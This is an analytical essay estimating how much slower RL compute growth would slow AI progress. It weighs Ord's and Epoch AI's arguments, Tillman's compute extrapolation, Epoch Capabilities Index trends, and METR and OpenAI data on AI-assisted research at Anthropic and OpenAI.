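On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16 points to the AIME score. At that rate, growing RL compute tenfold every four months (three orders of magnitude a year) would add 48 points a year. Slowing to fourfold growth a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) would cut the yearly gain to a little under 10 points, about a fifth as much.

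This assumes that RL compute alone produced the slope and that the slope holds at much higher compute. Nobody outside the labs has checked the slope beyond o3. Another 48 points would also have to be measured on a harder test with the same slope, because o3 was already near the top of the AIME scale.

The factor of five is more reliable than the point estimates, because it is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the slope were twice as steep, the yearly gain would fall from 96 points to 19, still a fivefold drop. But if RL compute had been growing tenfold every five months, and total training compute grew sixfold a year, the drop would be about threefold.

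A fivefold drop in the contribution from RL compute growth would slow overall progress by less than fivefold, because progress has other sources. If RL compute growth produced a share w of all improvement before convergence, and everything else continues as before, the new pace is 1 − 0.8w times the old one.

| Share of progress from RL compute (w) | Pace after convergence | Speed-up needed elsewhere to keep the old pace |
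|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% of the old pace | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 60% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 36% | 4.2 times |

Josh You's 2025 forecast is consistent with all three rows, since he thought progress might slow unless better data or algorithms had produced most of the gains. Nobody has measured w for a frontier model.

### Paying for longer answers

Toby Ord expects progress from compute alone to slow greatly. He argues that once further RL becomes too expensive, developers will have to get their gains by letting models write more tokens per task. He considers this a poorer kind of progress because a model that thinks for longer solves more problems without becoming more intelligent. He fears that developers are "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

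Longer answers are also expensive, because the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. By Ord's rule, RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same improvement. A year of RL growth at the 2025 rate was therefore equivalent to a 30-fold increase in tokens per answer, while a year of fourfold growth is equivalent to only a doubling. To make up the difference through longer answers alone, a developer would have to make them about 16 times longer every year, and the cost of serving each one would rise in proportion.

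Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, serve tokens more cheaply, and teach models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Chips also get cheaper for the same work. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

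A five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost doesn't quite cancel a 16-fold rise, so the cost of a frontier-level answer would still rise between 1.6 and 3 times a year. The comparison also overstates the case for Epoch AI's side, because some of the fall in cost probably came from RL itself. GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini, and under Ord's rule, savings of that kind come from extra RL compute. If RL growth slows, that part of the price decline should slow as well. Epoch AI also cautions that very small models may never make good general agents and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained by imitation.

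The disagreement is partly about whose progress is meant. Customers who can wait a year benefit from the price declines Epoch AI describes, but advancing the frontier requires someone to pay the high initial price. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new and harder tasks tend to need many more tokens. How much that matters depends on what the work would cost if a person did it, a point Epoch AI credits to Ryan Greenblatt.

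Epoch AI also doubts the slope behind Ord's argument. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe gave more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. If a developer doubled its slope just as its RL growth fell to fourfold a year, it would gain 19 points instead of 10, so the gain would shrink by a factor of two and a half instead of five. This would be a one-time benefit, and the slope would have to keep getting steeper to hold the pace for longer.

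### Thinking for longer than in training

Ord and Epoch AI both assume that a developer can always get better results by letting a model think longer. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that this wasn't always true. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL may gain nothing from writing a million once it is in use. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 were like this. Some newer models keep improving well past the most compute they ever used on a task in training, which he calls compute extrapolation.

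His definition ignores rare outliers in training. Let N be the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. A model shows compute extrapolation if it keeps getting better above N, and Tillman describes how much with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope, p, compares the gains above N with a projection of the gains below it:

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

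Here C is the compute spent on the task and f is the curve fitted to results below N. If p is 0.5 and a model gains 30 points for every tenfold increase in thinking up to N, the next tenfold increase adds 15 points.

The distinction matters for convergence because it determines whether inference scaling depends on RL compute. A model like o1 has to be trained on rollouts ten times longer to give useful answers ten times longer. With the same number of rollouts, that takes at least ten times the RL compute, so a limit on RL compute also limits how long the model can usefully think. With compute extrapolation, a developer can raise inference compute on a hard problem without another large RL run.

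Tillman thinks this ability emerged in roughly the past year and may exist only in some fields. He expects it to come more easily where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and computer security, and to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and working in teams. If he is right, the most impressive results will keep advancing quickly for anyone willing to pay, while everyday products will improve more slowly. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence, because developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training.

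### The index since the first reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If convergence had slowed progress sharply by early 2026, the best score should have started rising more slowly.

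| Leading model | Released | Score | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 166 | 12 |

The index rose about 15 points a year up to December 2025 and at about the same rate over the next nine months. The rise was slowest in the last interval, but the scores have margins of error of a few points, so a difference between 18 and 12 over a few months means little.

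The index also allows a rough test of whether growth in RL compute caused nearly all of the gains. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 4.4 points higher, four months later. If the extra compute caused that whole gain, tenfold growth every four months was worth about 13 points a year, almost the entire trend. Slowing to fourfold growth a year would have cut the gain to under 3 points a year, and the index would have risen by about 2 points over the nine months after December 2025, but it rose by 11. So either RL compute was still growing much faster than fourfold a year in 2026, or it never caused most of the gain, or something else sped up to replace it.

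Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the earlier acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures of progress, then compared how well the curves predicted the later data. For three of the measures (the capabilities index, METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, and a combined mathematics index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply as the other.

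The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI suggests recent RL training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

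The timing makes it less clear that RL caused the acceleration. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths to October 2024. Estimated break dates are imprecise, so the five-month gap may not be real. But longer answers, heavier RL and the first reasoning models all arrived within a short period, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to separate their effects.

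### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better access to Anthropic than any outside index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models from August to late October, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research.

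METR warned that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

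The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is good evidence that progress doesn't have to follow compute closely. It is not evidence that RL compute grew slowly, since RL's share of total training compute could have risen.

That leaves room for a different explanation. After METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration may be the one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced large-scale RL, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. The industry's best score is not rising about four times as fast as before reasoning models, as it would be if AI assistance had doubled the pace again for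 everyone.

Epoch AI's scores give this partial support. Anthropic's best public models gained about 13 points a year from early 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But most of that increase depends on Fable 5. If the series ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the rate is only 16 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar observation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks someone could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR saw those models and nostalgebraist did not, so METR's view deserves more weight on whether progress accelerated. Neither account of the cause is easy to dismiss.

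The 80% figure has a further problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stays fixed, doubling the pace of software progress would take about 3.5 times as much effective labour. If R&D compute also doubles, it would take only twice as much. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra R&D compute is taken into account. His argument relies on what Anthropic would have had reason to do, so it shows that the 80% figure is fragile but doesn't establish a better one.

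### Real work inside the labs

Benchmarks mostly consist of neat tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how often the company's agents finish research work that staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

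According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models. Agents are therefore still weak at the work that would do most to ease the shortage of RL tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, which could raise or lower the success rates.

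Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws the opposite lesson from the same data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the length of the longest tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. A forecast based on the capabilities index would put OpenAI's figure 33 times higher, at about nine hours. Naam also finds that the length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

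Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a capable programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold. His point about growth is more serious because it concerns the pace of progress.

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check if we assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. That factor is 2 for the March figures and about 1.6 for the October figures. If we take the middle of each range as the task length, the two lines give the following.

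| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | About 1.5 hours | About 5.5 hours | 3.6-fold |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Naam's rule of thumb is that the length of task agents can do doubles with every five points on the index. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose at 16.4 points a year, which implies nearly fourfold growth in task length over seven months. Actual growth was close to that at a success rate of about a third, but far from it at 80%. The bottom row extrapolates to tasks much shorter than any in the data, so its closeness to Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

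On this reading, agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and only a little better at reliably finishing short ones. RL may be part of the reason, because it gets little feedback from tasks that a model nearly always completes. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described how this could continue, with models becoming extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but remaining persistently worse in real use. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent.

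### Why the index did not bend

The simplest explanation is that growth in RL compute at the frontier had not yet slowed. The estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra imply that OpenAI increased total training compute perhaps 12 to 24 times in thirteen months. It could have raised RL compute by the same factor without changing RL's share of the total, and by more if that share was still below half in August 2025. OpenAI was catching up with the largest runs, which it can do only once, so a slowdown at OpenAI would appear in the models after Astra.

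Renewed pretraining could explain OpenAI's progress in 2026 almost as well. The perplexity figures for OpenAI's models fell steeply during the year, and The Decoder suggested that GPT-5.5 could serve as the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had for o1 and o3. The chess experiments suggest a better base model also raises the gain from each further increase in RL compute. But the timing is at most suggestive, because the index rose just as fast in 2025, when OpenAI's base models were barely improving.

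More inference clearly contributed. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each question, and some of them set the records on the index. The Pro version of GPT-5 scored only 0.3 points above the standard one, but the gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each gap is within the margin of error, but compute extrapolation would produce this steady widening. Between August 2025 and April 2026 OpenAI's best score rose by 11.7 points, and without the Pro versions it would have risen by 8.7. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from the extra compute per question. The standard versions may also have used more tokens over time, so the true share could be larger.

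Better algorithms and training tasks almost certainly contributed, though their share is hard to estimate. Epoch AI thinks that the slope of RL scaling has improved since o3 largely because of better and more varied tasks, and that developers used much of their RL effort to reach new fields instead of pushing further in mathematics and coding. That breadth raises a model's score on an index made of many benchmarks. A developer can gain it by applying a known recipe to a field where RL has barely begun, which takes little compute, as the first round of RL did.

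The strongest evidence that AI helps with research comes from Anthropic, where METR saw the data. The evidence from OpenAI suggests a more modest effect. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. They described developing some ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, only for GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. That shows the agents are valuable, but not that they make research several times faster. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Dwarkesh Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive,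 because the work gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weakest.

These explanations overlap. AI help produces better algorithms, a better base model raises the return to RL, and RL lets a model use longer answers. Growth in RL and pretraining compute together probably explains most of OpenAI's pace through 2026, because its total training compute grew much faster than the industry trend. AI assistance and extra R&D compute are a better guess for Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending on inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration but leave open how much of it came from AI.

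### What faster RL growth would have added

A steady index doesn't rule out a large slowdown in the progress that comes from RL. If growth in RL compute slowed at the end of 2025 and other sources of progress sped up just enough to compensate, the index would look the same as if RL compute had never mattered. Such compensation is likely, because a developer that finds RL getting expensive will move chips and staff to wherever they yield more progress.

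The progress lost to the slowdown depends on w, the share of progress that had been coming from RL compute. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year both before and after the slowdown. If w was 20%, RL compute added 3 points a year before the slowdown and 0.6 after, so the index would have risen by about 17 points a year if RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months. If w was 50%, the index would have risen by 21. The published record fits both values equally well, and it also fits no slowdown in RL growth at all.

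Isolating the effect of RL compute would take two models with the same base, data and training recipe, one given much more RL compute than the other, and both tested with the same amount of thinking. Shen and colleagues did this for chess, but no frontier developer has published such a pair, and the models they do release differ in almost everything. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve, in METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

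The faster scenario also could not have lasted long. Increasing RL compute three orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4's would have taken at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 15 times what all of Colossus II could do in three months.
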